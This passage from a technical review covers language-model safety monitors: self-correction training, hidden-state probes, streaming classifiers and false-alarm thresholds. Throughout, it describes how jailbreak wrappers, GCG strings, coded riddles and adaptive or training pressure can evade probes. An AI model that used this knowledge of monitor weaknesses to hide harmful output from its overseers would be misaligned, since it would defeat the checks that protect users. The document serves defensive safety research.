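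Models that reason before answering can correct themselves before the answer begins, so they don't have to delete any of it. But a bad start to the reasoning can make these models much less safe. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) made four models continue from the first 200 words of a less safe model's reasoning, and average safety scores fell by 36.4%.

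The RECAP method uses bad starts during reinforcement learning, giving the model flawed reasoning to continue from. Harmful requests come with reasoning that favours complying, and harmless requests with reasoning that favours refusing. The model earns a high reward only if its final answer overrides the supplied reasoning. Compared with the same reinforcement learning without bad starts, RECAP raised safety scores by 12.3% on plain harmful requests and 21.0% on jailbreaks. It also raised helpfulness by 7.8% on harmless requests that models often refuse. The harmless cases train the model to abandon a mistaken refusal, which the reset training did not do.

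RECAP takes its bad starts from other models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, argue that these differ from the mistakes a model makes itself, and that a model's mistakes also change as training proceeds. Their method works as follows:

1. Monitor. A separate guard model labels each token of the reasoning as safe or unsafe.
2. Store. If two labels in a row are unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first unsafe token and saves the opening. New openings gradually replace old ones.
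3. Recover. The model continues from a saved opening and earns a reward if its final answer is safe. On harmless requests, it must also not refuse.

After this training, Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers to one set of jailbreaks rose from 56.0% to 95.1%, compared with 82.8% for plain reinforcement learning and 80.2% for RECAP. Its compliance with harmless requests that sound harmful fell from 98.8% to 96.4%, and its score on competition mathematics rose from 60.0% to 62.3%.

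The trained models still often failed to recover when the harm was less obvious. On reasoning traces that drift gradually towards compliance, two DeepSeek models recovered in only 23.5% and 37% of cases with this training, and never without it. The guard model is needed only during training, so a separate monitor can help a model learn to correct itself even if the finished model runs without one.

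### Whether the model recognises harm

A model could learn to reset in the right places by reacting to the request, without judging whether its own text is harmful. The Llama model reset on half of the harmful requests and almost never on ordinary ones, and it sometimes withdrew a refusal, which suggests that the request had some influence. But the request can't be the only cue, because the models of Sel, Keshava and colleagues also responded to harmful passages in answers that had begun harmlessly.

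Another possibility is that the model detects text it did not write. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that post-trained models predict the next token with more certainty after their own text than after another model's. In experiments by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, a mismatch in style mainly affected whether a model recognised inserted text as foreign, while a mismatch with the model's own preferences mainly affected whether it returned to its usual answer. Supervised training on inserted openings could teach a model to use either cue, which would help explain why the training worked so much better on inserted text than on the model's own.

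Some evidence counts against this explanation. Asvin G. and Lindsey found almost no difference in certainty in models of about 2 billion parameters. Yet after supervised training, Gemma-2-2B reset in 56.7% of prefilling attacks and only 2.0% of GCG attacks, a gap similar to Llama's. After DPO, Llama also reset in 69% of GCG attacks, although its training pairs still came from a dataset. Zhang, Chi and colleagues suggest that the strange strings in GCG attacks interfere with resetting, which would produce the same gap.

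Position is a third possible cue. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested models that had learned to refuse mid-answer from the examples of Qi and colleagues. The refusal rate fell as the harmful passage grew longer, to about 40% after 500 tokens. A longer harmful passage contains more evidence of harm, so a model that recognises harm should become more likely to stop. The tested models had evidently learned something closer to "refuse if the answer starts badly". By contrast, models with Self-ReSET training recovered about equally well from short and long stretches of unsafe reasoning.

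Researchers could separate these explanations by varying the request, the partial answer and its author independently. A model that detects harm should reset after a harmful passage even if the request was harmless and the model wrote the passage itself. It should not reset after a harmless passage from another model, or after its own refusal of a harmful request. The passages would also need to match in subject, length and style. Steering would add causal evidence. If resets depend on the harmfulness signal that Zhao and colleagues found, weakening that signal after a harmful passage should make a reset less likely.

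### One probability for detection and control

The reset token clearly does only the third of the four jobs that self-correction requires, which is intervening. Any judgement of the output and any comparison with what comes next happen somewhere in the same network that writes the answer. The only visible result is the probability of one token, which serves as both the warning and the signal to stop.

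The probability of the reset token does not measure conflict. The energy formula of Botvinick and colleagues gives the same value if the reset token has a probability of 0.9 and the next harmful word 0.1, or if the two are swapped, but the model is likely to reset only in the first case. Resetting also works best when the reset token has almost no competition, which is when conflict is low. The network may still compare a judgement with its planned output before it produces this probability, but nobody has shown that it does.

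Sharing one set of weights saves compute because no second model has to run. It also lets an attack disable both the judgement and the intervention by lowering the reset token's probability. In the adaptive attack, Llama reset only 36.5% of the time, but the attack still succeeded much less often than it did against the control.

The fourth job, adjusting later behaviour, is largely untested. The withdrawn text stays in context, so it can influence the rest of the same answer. But the safety tests score single answers, so they don't show whether a model that has just reset behaves more cautiously on the next request.

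### Text and actions that cannot be withdrawn

A reset deletes text from the final output, which protects the user only if they haven't read it yet. Most chat services *stream* their answers, showing each piece of text as the model writes it. Because a reset could come at any point, a service could avoid ever showing withdrawn text only by holding back every answer until the model either resets or finishes. The extra second that Zhang, Chi and colleagues measured covers only the wait for the first token that survives, not the wait for the full answer.

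Deleting a short passage requires less waiting. Sel, Keshava and colleagues propose a small buffer that holds back the latest tokens. The buffer must be at least as long as the passage the model may need to delete. At 50 tokens per second, for example, hiding a 100-token passage means showing everything two seconds late. If the model detects the fault only after the passage has left the buffer, the user will already have seen the passage.

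Commercial services that filter streamed text face the same choice. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default mode that holds back pieces of the response and checks them before sending them. Microsoft has described an asynchronous filter that returns text without buffering it, to reduce delay. When Anthropic's classifiers stop a streamed answer, the response includes the text streamed up to that point, and the developer has to reset the conversation before continuing.

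Actions are harder to take back than text. A model that works as an agent can send emails, run code or delete files, and removing the tokens that gave the command does not reverse its effects. It could even make matters worse, because the record the user sees would no longer mention the action. An agent therefore needs to check a command before running it. If it detects a fault later, it has to report what it did and, where possible, repair the damage.

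## Separate monitors that read a model's hidden states

The models in the previous section could stop themselves only by making a reset or backtracking token probable enough. A separate monitor does the detection instead, by computing a score from the model's hidden states. A fixed rule then turns the score into an action, so developers can adjust the threshold or the response without retraining the model.

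### Multiplying harmfulness by compliance

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior*, built a monitor called SafeSwitch from two probes. One estimates the probability that a request is harmful, and the other the probability that the model will comply with it. They used two because the boundary between harmful and harmless requests was nearly perpendicular to the boundary between compliance and refusal in the deeper layers. SafeSwitch multiplies the two estimates:

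u = p_harmful × p_comply

If u exceeds 0.5, the software switches on a *refusal head*. This is an addition to the network's last set of weights, which convert hidden states into scores for the next token. Han and colleagues trained the refusal head on refusals written by GPT-4 that explain why the request is a problem.

Suppose the first probe scores a request for a bomb recipe 0.9 for harmfulness. If the second probe scores it 0.8 for compliance, u = 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the refusal head switches on. If the model is already about to refuse, the second probe might give 0.1, so u = 0.09 and the head stays off. A request for a cake recipe might score 0.05 for harmfulness and 0.95 for compliance, so u is about 0.05 and the model answers normally.

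Apart from a factor of 2, this matches Botvinick and colleagues' energy formula for two responses, E = 2a₁a₂. Both formulas give high values only when two incompatible things are active together. Han and colleagues compare SafeSwitch to "System 2" thinking, the reflective reasoning people use to check a remark before making it, and don't present it as a conflict monitor.

Energy between rival outputs falls towards zero when a model is confident in a harmful answer. SafeSwitch avoids this weakness by multiplying two probe outputs that can both be close to 1: the probability that the request is harmful and the probability that the model will comply. If these are 0.9 and 0.99, their product, u, is 0.89. But u only detects compliance with harmful requests. If a model is about to refuse a harmless request and both probes give 0.05, u is almost zero. Detecting needless refusals would take a second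 product, (1 − p_harmful) × (1 − p_comply), which is 0.90 in this case.

The request probe reads the last token of the prompt, while the compliance probe waits until the model has written three tokens. Waiting made compliance easier to predict but harmfulness harder to predict. For Llama-3.1-8B, the combined monitor reached an F1 score (a type of average of the share of harmful answers detected and the share of alarms that are right) above 90%. Because SafeSwitch decides early in the answer, its timing is closer to that of conflict before a response, the proposed source of the N2, than to that of conflict after an error. It can't respond to harm that develops later in the answer.

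The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B. SORRY-Bench and TrustLLM contain harmful requests.

| Version | Harmful requests answered, SORRY-Bench | Harmful requests answered, TrustLLM | Score on harmless requests that sound harmful | Win rate on open questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1% | 19.2% | 73.5 | 32.6% |
| With a safety prompt | 49.4% | 10.4% | 63.5 | 29.9% |
| Refusal head always on | 2.3% | 4.5% | 36.5 | 17.2% |
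| SafeSwitch | 6.6% | 7.6% | 62.5 | 30.6% |

Han and colleagues report a reduction in harmful outputs of over 80%. Across the four models they tested, the reduction was 85% to 91% on SORRY-Bench but only 61% to 74% on TrustLLM. They had also trained the refusal head on requests from both benchmarks. When they trained it on TrustLLM alone, Llama still answered 29.6% of the SORRY-Bench requests.

The third and fourth rows use the same refusal head, so the difference between them comes from the monitor. Selectively switching on the head kept most of the safety and avoided most of the damage to ordinary answers. SafeSwitch still lowered the score on harmless requests that sound harmful, by 9 to 23.5 points depending on the model. None of the baselines switched on the head using the request probe alone, so the results don't show how much the comparison with compliance adds.

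### What the last prompt token misses

Because u is the product of two estimates between 0 and 1, it can't exceed either one. If a jailbreak lowers the harmfulness estimate to 0.2, u stays below 0.5 even if the model is certain to comply. SafeSwitch therefore depends on the request probe, which reads a single hidden state.

Doda (2026), in *Before the Last Token*, tested how often such a probe fails, using SafeSwitch-style probes in three models. The probes were trained on plain harmful and harmless requests. The test set contained new harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in standard jailbreak prompts such as role play, and harmless requests from XSTest that sound harmful.

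| Model | Plain harmful requests detected | Wrapped requests detected, last token | Wrapped requests detected, whole prompt | False alarms, last token | False alarms, whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0% | 72.2% | 98.1% | 23.0% | 9.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 86.9% | 97.0% | 32.5% | 15.0% |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0% | 63.6% | 97.0% | 36.0% | 6.0% |

For OLMo3, the last-token rates on wrapped requests give a d′ of only about 0.7, so a different threshold would not solve the problem. Giving the probe sixteen times as many internal units didn't reliably help either, since detection rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama but fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3.

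The information seems to be present earlier in the prompt. In 279 of the missed jailbreaks, Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapper, and the same probe gave a high score there every time. The score had fallen by the last token. However, the probe also gave a high score somewhere in every XSTest prompt, which makes this evidence weaker than it looks. An alarm triggered by any high-scoring token would have flagged all of the harmless requests.

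Doda's alternative, shown in the "whole prompt" columns, looks at how the hidden states change over the prompt. It fits one statistical model to sequences of hidden states from harmful prompts and another to those from harmless ones. The score is the average difference in log-probability per token:

s = (1/T) [log p(sequence | harmful) − log p(sequence | harmless)]

where T is the number of tokens. Both models learned only from plain requests, yet this method recovered 90% to 94% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probe had missed. It might partly detect the wrappers themselves, which look unlike ordinary prompts. Testing it on harmless requests in the same wrappers would settle this. Doda presents the method as a diagnosis of the probe's failures and not as a finished detector.

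These results mean that a disguised request may never activate SafeSwitch's refusal head, even if the model represented the harm a few tokens earlier. A better request probe would cover more of the prompt, but it would still have to classify the request before the model answers.

### Inserting a header to read the answer

A monitor that judges the answer has to read hidden states while the model writes. The obvious place is the latest token, but Zhang, Estornell and colleagues found a better one. Chat software marks the start of the model's turn with a few fixed tokens, the *assistant header*. Their method, Any-Depth Alignment, inserts this header again partway through the answer:

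1. At regular checkpoints, for example every 100 tokens, the software makes a temporary copy of the conversation so far.
2. It adds the assistant header to the copy, as if the model's turn were starting again.
3. In one version, the model writes up to 20 more tokens, and the software looks for a refusal. In the other, a linear probe reads the hidden state at the header.
4. If the check finds a refusal or harm, the software stops the answer. Otherwise it discards the copy and the original answer continues.

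The version that checks for a refusal comes close to detecting conflict directly. The model continues the harmful answer in one copy of the conversation and refuses in the other, which gives the software two incompatible responses to the same text.

The table extends the first section's comparison on Gemma 2 to more defences and to four sets of harmful requests, again after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Each range spans the results on the four sets.

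| Defence | Harmful answers refused or blocked | Refusals or alarms on XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1% | 14.0% |
| Training on mid-answer refusals | 47–61% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is harmful | 95–99% | 20.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 (separate model) | 91–95% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian (separate model) | 96–100% | 8.6% |
| Inserted header, check for refusal | 79–94% | 6.2% |
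| Inserted header, probe | 99.7–100% | 0.4% |

The errors in the last column are the model's own refusals for the first two rows and alarms from the added check for the others. The probe therefore added very few false alarms, but it did not prevent Gemma's own refusals of harmless requests.

The harmful answers in this test came from a different model, which the researchers had deliberately made unsafe, so a probe could have done well partly by detecting text written by another model. Tests with jailbreak prompts make this less likely to be the whole explanation, because in those tests the model writes the harmful answer itself. Four such attacks succeeded against Gemma more than half the time on average, and the probe reduced that rate to 2%.

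Whether a model refuses after the header depends on its safety training. Without the header, Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) refused less than 25% of the time after 100 harmful tokens. With the header, it refused over 95% of the time, even after 500 harmful tokens. In a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, the header produced fewer refusals, but the probe still detected nearly all the harmful answers. The DeepSeek model evidently contained information about harm that its output did not reflect, even when the header prompted it to start again.

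### Why the header works better than the latest token

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues trained two probes on the same harmful and harmless conversations, one on hidden states at the latest token and the other on those at the inserted header. The header probe was at least 99.5% accurate in every model family and consistently better than the latest-token probe. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference grew as the answer went on. Hidden states at the header separated harmful from harmless answers more clearly, while those at the latest token became more mixed.

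One reason is probably that the two hidden states serve different purposes. The state at the latest token is mainly used to predict the next word, so it varies with grammar and subject. The header comes just before a trained model begins to refuse or help, so safety training favors encoding information about harm there.

Harm scores vary with the token at which the probe reads them, so using a fixed token also removes one source of variation. But this can't be the full explanation, because an inserted newline is also fixed and worked less well. The word for the assistant's role worked best, sometimes better than the end of the complete header.

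The header also makes the model process the request and its partial answer again, so the hidden state there comes from a new computation rather than the one that chose the latest word. This makes it a second-order signal, like the state at the newline after Gemma's trivia answers. However, the harmful text is still in the context, so the judgement is only partly independent of the answer.

Inserting text to bring out a clearer signal is a form of *prompted probing*, a term used in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025). It takes little extra computation in this case because the software can reuse the model's stored results for earlier tokens. A check took about 25 milliseconds regardless of the answer's length, while a separate guard model took nearly 500 milliseconds on a 10,000-token answer. But harm that begins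 just after one check continues until the next.

### Monitors that run at every token

Monitoring every token removes the wait for a checkpoint, but it makes training harder because most datasets label only the whole answer. Suppose two answers share a harmless opening and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. If every token gets the label of its answer, the probe learns to give the shared opening a score of 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

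Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, solve this problem at Anthropic by giving the most suspicious tokens the most weight in training. The weight of token t is

w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / Σ exp(z / τ)

where z is the probe's score, averaged over 16 tokens, the sum runs over the answer, and τ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. With τ = 1, a token with a score of 3 counts about 1,100 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful answer, the harmless opening therefore hardly affects training. In a harmless answer, a token that the probe mistakes for harmful dominates, so the probe learns not to repeat the mistake.

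Early in training, the scores are close to random, so this rule could emphasise arbitrary tokens. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) uses nearly equal weights at first and moves towards the rule's weights as the scores spread out. SingProbe is a set of open probes for 29 models and slows them down by less than 0.5%. It produces separate scores at every token for the type of request, the safety of the answer so far and the risk that the answer contains made-up information.

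SingProbe's training data addresses two problems in earlier probes. It includes harmful and harmless requests with similar wording, so alarming words alone don't reliably indicate harm. It also pairs harmful requests with both refusals and harmful answers, which prevents the probe from judging an answer by the request alone.

The monitor in *AERIC* (2026) predicts harm before it appears. Its training data marks where harmful text begins, and one part of the monitor learns to predict whether that point is close. A second part looks for signs that the answer is supportive or cautious, and a third for signs that it has drifted away from safe answers to the same kind of prompt. The monitor combines their outputs f, c and r into a score and smooths it:

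g_t = f_t − αc_t + βr_t

m_t = 0.3g_t + 0.7m_{t−1}

The constants α and β set the influence of the second and third parts. Because of the smoothing, a single token with a score of 10 after a run of zeros raises m only to 3, whereas three in a row raise it to about 6.6. The monitor raises an alarm when m reaches a threshold. The monitor is closer to the reward account of the error-related negativity (ERN) than to the conflict account, because it predicts how the answer will turn out rather than measuring competition.

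The three parts have only 387 trainable parameters in total. On harmful advice, the monitor's AUROC was 0.858, compared with 0.822 for Qwen3Guard-Stream, a separate model that checks text as it appears. The confidence intervals overlap, so the two may be equally accurate. The difference in speed is clearer, with AERIC slowing answers to a set of harmful requests by 2.3% and Qwen3Guard-Stream by 79%.

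AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 47% to 74% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the benchmark, with a threshold chosen to limit false alarms to 10% on its calibration data. These are alarm rates for requests, so they don't show how many harmful answers AERIC would have stopped. The paper also doesn't specify what should happen after an alarm.

### Switching a correction on and off

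*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu and colleagues, 2026) combines a monitor for vision-language models with a correction that is active only when needed. At each step, a small classifier estimates from the last hidden state whether the answer is about to become harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software adds a trained correction to some of the network's weights for the next K steps. The count restarts each time the estimate passes the threshold again.

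With K = 3, an alarm at token 10 turns the correction on for tokens 11, 12 and 13. If another alarm follows at token 12, the correction lasts through token 15. The correction can't affect token 10, because the same computation produces both the alarm and that token's probabilities.

This timing resembles the control loop of Botvinick and colleagues, in which conflict on one trial changes control on the next. The renewable window also acts similarly to the parameter λ in their model, since both make control outlast the signal that triggered it. However, SafeRI's control is fully on or fully off, and its classifier measures approaching harm instead of conflict.

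To train the correction, Ma and colleagues cut unsafe answers just before the first clearly harmful token and added a transition such as "I should stop here" and a safe continuation. The correction learns to produce the transition and continuation, but not the text before the cut. The classifier learns to recognise the hidden state at the cut. Harm often develops gradually, so the choice of where to cut is partly arbitrary. An early cut leads to needless corrections, while a late one lets through some harmful text, which SafeRI does not withdraw.

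Deciding when to switch the correction off is also complicated, because Ma and colleagues trained the classifier on hidden states from the uncorrected model. While the correction is on, the classifier reads states that the correction has changed, so a low score might mean that the danger has passed, or only that these states differ from those in its training data.

### Probes in commercial use

Several AI companies now use probes as a first filter. In Anthropic's design, a linear probe reads all the layers of the model as it writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, examines the request and the answer together. The final score combines both:

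z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

A false alarm from the probe does little harm, since it usually leads only to a second check. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system alongside real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of queries. The system used about an eighth as much computation as an earlier version in which a small language model did the first check.

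The researchers also paid people to attack the system with questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In about 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious weakness, a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Attacks on the earlier version had found five such weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find about 1.7, so finding one doesn't show that the probe made the system more robust. The results show that the probe made the system much cheaper to run, with no sign that it became less safe.

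*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes developed at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the prompt alone. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts, because training on long ones took 22 times the resources, and then tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens.

| How the monitor combines the tokens | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
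|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest single scores | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reads the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging the token scores fails because the harmful part is a tiny share of the prompt. Suppose each token of a 100-token attack scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9993, compared with −1 without the attack. Taking the highest scores detects the attack but also raises false alarms on isolated harmless tokens, as in Doda's experiment. Averaging over ten neighbouring tokens before taking the highest value avoids most errors of both kinds.

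The ten-token probe still missed 42% of attacks that Gemini had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. A combined system used the probe's decision when its score was clearly high or low and sent the rest, around 8% of cases, to Gemini. Its overall error was lower than that of either the probe or Gemini alone, although the error bars were wide. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings shaped the probes Google now uses with Gemini. They say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

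OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes "activation classifiers" that monitor two models, Sol and Terra, in sensitive subject areas and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. According to SecurityWeek, output pauses when a real-time classifier flags something. The security company NeuralTrust says a separate check then determines whether the answer is blocked or resumes. NeuralTrust also describes a similar arrangement for cybersecurity in Claude Opus 5, where a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a language model.

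In these systems, the probe gives an early warning, a second system checks more carefully, and ordinary software stops the answer. Unlike a model with a reset token, the model that writes the answer does not need to detect the problem or stop itself.

### How independent a probe is

A second monitor is most useful when it catches what the first one misses. Suppose two monitors miss harmful answers at rates m₁ and m₂, and the system raises an alarm if either does. Then the share of harmful answers that both miss is

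m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 10% and their misses are unrelated, only 1% get through. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get through. If the two always miss the same answers, the second monitor adds nothing.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two separate classifiers that read text. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. Combining the probe with the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers, even though the smaller classifier requires far more computation than a probe. Noise in the probe's scores could have lowered agreement, but it would not have improved the combination.

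This independence has limits. The probe and the classifiers were all built on Anthropic's models and learned from the same kind of data. If that data leaves out a type of harm, all three may miss it. The researchers also chose the weights of each combination on the same attacks they used to test it, which makes all the combinations look somewhat better than they are.

A probe is separate from the process that writes the answer, because it has its own weights and a fixed rule for what happens when it flags something. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models. One model had learned to refuse mid-answer, and did so in 90% of cases when its answer began with 100 harmful tokens. After 50 steps of training on harmless instructions, that rate fell to 10%. The header probe still caught over 99% of harmful answers after 1,000 steps. When they trained Gemma on harmful answers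 instead, the probe still caught about 90%.

However, the probe relies on the same hidden states as the output, so it can't detect harm that the model hasn't represented in them. Other failures occur because the probe reads too few tokens or layers, and developers can correct these by having it read more. The jailbreaks that Doda's last-token probe missed were mostly detectable from the rest of the prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe became less accurate when it read fewer layers.

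It is unclear how common that second kind of failure is. Some attackers ask for answers in code, such as a riddle in which an acid becomes "winter's breath". A classifier that reads only the answer may not flag it. But to give useful instructions, the model has to work out what the riddle refers to, so its hidden states may reveal more than its text. However, a model can represent a subject without representing it as harmful, which may be why the harmfulness signal was weak under CodeAttack.

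SafeSwitch is especially vulnerable to shared errors because both of its probes read the same model. A disguise that makes a request look harmless can lower the first probe's estimate and also make the model more willing to comply. The product of the two probes' estimates then falls as the danger rises. Using a separate model to judge the request would make it less likely that both models fail together, though the same disguise might work on both.

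Training can also reduce a probe's independence. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues suggest using the signal at the header as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training would then reward any change that lowers the probe's score, including changes that hide harmful content from the probe without making the answer safer. Developers who did this would need another monitor, not used in the training, to check whether the answers had become safer.

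## When a monitor should interrupt: thresholds, false alarms and drift

A monitor produces a score, and its developers still have to decide how high the score must be before the software interrupts an answer. The control rule of Botvinick and colleagues does not settle this, because it ignores what control costs and what is at stake. In a later theory, Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, proposed that the brain chooses how much control to exert by weighing its benefits against its cost:

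EVC(signal, state) = Σ Pr(outcome | signal, state) × Value(outcome) − Cost(signal)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes. A control signal has an identity (what to control) and an intensity (how strongly to control it), and its cost rises with its intensity. The state is the current situation, including how difficult the task is. Conflict is one source of information about the state, along with errors, delays and pain. The cost term reflects evidence that people avoid mentally demanding tasks, sometimes giving up a reward to do so.

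Suppose a correct response is worth 10 points and a mistake is worth nothing. A person is right 60% of the time without control, 85% with weak control and 92% with strong control, and the effort subtracts 1 point for weak control and 2 for strong control. The expected values are then 6, 7.5 and 7.2, so weak control is best. If a correct response is worth 20 points, the expected values are 12, 16 and 16.4, so strong control is best.

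### The threshold rule

The same reasoning gives a rule for interrupting a language model. Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, L the loss from letting a harmful answer through and C the cost of stopping a harmless one. Letting the answer continue has an expected loss of pL, and stopping it has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Stopping is better when pL > (1 − p)C, which means

p > C / (C + L)

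If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, L = 50C and the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. A developer who stops only answers that are more likely harmful than not treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Each interruption, justified or not, may also carry a fixed penalty K for delay and computation. K corresponds to the cost term in the theory and raises the threshold to (C + K) / (C + L).

The rule requires a probability, but a probe's score usually isn't one. Developers often train probes on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, but harmful answers are much rarer in use. If 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, a score of 0.5 from such a probe corresponds to a probability of 0.1%, even if the score was accurate on the balanced data. A probability of 2% corresponds to a score of about 0.95.

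The rarity of harmful answers also affects what share of alarms are correct. If 1 in 1,000 answers is harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful answers and raises false alarms on 1% of harmless ones will stop 95 harmful answers and 999 harmless ones in every 100,000. Only 8.7% of its alarms are then correct. With L = 50C, the monitor is still worth using, because it prevents losses of 4,750C while its false alarms add 999C.

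A higher threshold would reduce the total loss. The 8.7% is an average over all the alarms, including those with very high scores. If the scores of harmful and harmless answers follow bell curves of equal width, an answer right at this monitor's threshold has only a 0.4% chance of being harmful. Raising the threshold until that chance is 2% leaves 89 justified interruptions and about 307 false ones, and cuts the total loss, including misses, from 1,249C to about 857C.

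Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds for their probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as misses. Harmless prompts far outnumber attacks, so one percentage point of false alarms is many more cases than one percentage point of misses, and the weighting doesn't mean they considered a single false alarm worse than a single miss. If 1 in 1,000 prompts were an attack, these weights would treat one miss as being as bad as about 100 false alarms. When they scored the finished probes, they gave false alarms on legitimate cybersecurity questions only a twenty-fifth of the weight of those on ordinary traffic, so the relative weight of misses and false alarms can also vary with the kind of request.

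### Detection at low false-alarm rates

A high AUROC does not guarantee good detection at the low false-alarm rates that such thresholds require. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that predict whether an AI agent will follow malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The agent attempted each task ten times. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts, but with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the agent followed the instructions at least once. Two other tests used monitors that combined a probe with information from the text. At the same setting, the monitor with an AUROC of 0.96 caught 64% of cases, while the one with an AUROC of 0.93 caught 72%.

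Gao also took a monitor that predicts refusals and retrained it to focus on false-alarm rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at the 10% setting it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% setting made detection worse. Gao had seen the test results before trying either version, so these results only illustrate that AUROC and detection at a given false-alarm setting can move in opposite directions.

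### Checking the same answer repeatedly

False alarms also depend on how often the monitor checks. If each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm on a harmless answer, and ten checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰ = 9.6%

In the example with 100,000 answers, that would mean about 9,550 false interruptions instead of 999.

Real checks are not independent, because each new check covers much of the text that earlier ones covered. If a harmless explanation of how nerve agents work triggers a probe at token 100, it will probably trigger it again at token 200. As Gao points out, without knowing how strongly the checks depend on each other, one can say only that the overall false-alarm rate lies between the rate for one check and the sum of the rates for all of them. Here, that is between 1% and 10%.

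Developers therefore need to measure false alarms per answer, not per check. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026) describes a simple way to control false alarms in a detector of AI-generated video. The detector keeps the highest score so far, which never falls as the video continues. If a threshold limits false alarms to 1% by the end of the video, it also limits them to 1% at every earlier point. For a language model, a developer would take the highest score from each of many complete harmless answers and use those scores to set the threshold.

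Setting a threshold takes more harmless examples as the permitted false-alarm rate falls. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless answers. The true false-alarm rate will exceed the permitted rate α only if all m answers fall outside the top-scoring share α of harmless answers, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping this probability below 5% takes 59 answers for a permitted rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten independent examples. One of Gao's tests had only 23 independent harmless tasks, too few to set a threshold for even a 10% rate.

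### From token scores to a decision

A monitor that scores every token also needs a rule for combining the scores. Tests by Kramár and colleagues showed that averaging over the whole text can hide a short harmful passage, while taking the maximum can cause a false alarm over a single harmless word. One compromise is to require evidence that lasts across several tokens.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) builds on the probes of Cunningham and colleagues. Training for those probes gives most weight to the most suspicious 16-token windows, so a few technical terms in a biologist's harmless question can cause a false alarm. He, Sel and colleagues instead train the probe on the average of the eight highest-scoring windows.

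Suppose one window in a harmless answer scores 8 and all the others score −2. The maximum is 8, but the average of the top eight windows is (8 − 14) / 8 = −0.75. If the top eight windows in a harmful answer each score 4, its maximum and average are both 4. A monitor that uses the maximum would therefore rank the harmless answer as more suspicious than the harmful one, an error that using the average avoids.

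The benefit can be smaller in practice because the windows overlap. Each window starts one token after the previous one, so one extreme token appears in 16 windows and could fill all eight places. A second part of the training reduces this risk by penalising uneven scores in harmless examples. Using the same penalty on harmful examples tended to hurt detection, probably because harmful content can occur in several separate places.

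When the probe is in use, the software also smooths the probe's scores. It gives each new score a weight of 0.1, so it smooths more heavily than AERIC, which uses a weight of 0.3.

On conversations about biology, the method improved detection at a 1% false-alarm rate by 35.55% compared with earlier streaming probes, although AUROC rose only from 0.974 to 0.982. The gains were smaller elsewhere. In repeated training runs on chemistry data, a version of AUROC limited to false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10% rose by 1.7 to 2.8 percentage points. For Llama, the gain was about as large as the variation between runs. On general high-stakes conversations, the gain was at most about one point.

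Long expert discussions full of technical terms still cause false alarms because they also produce sustained high scores. Waiting for more evidence also delays the alarm, so a dangerous one-line instruction could reach the user before the score rises far enough.

### Monitors that go out of date

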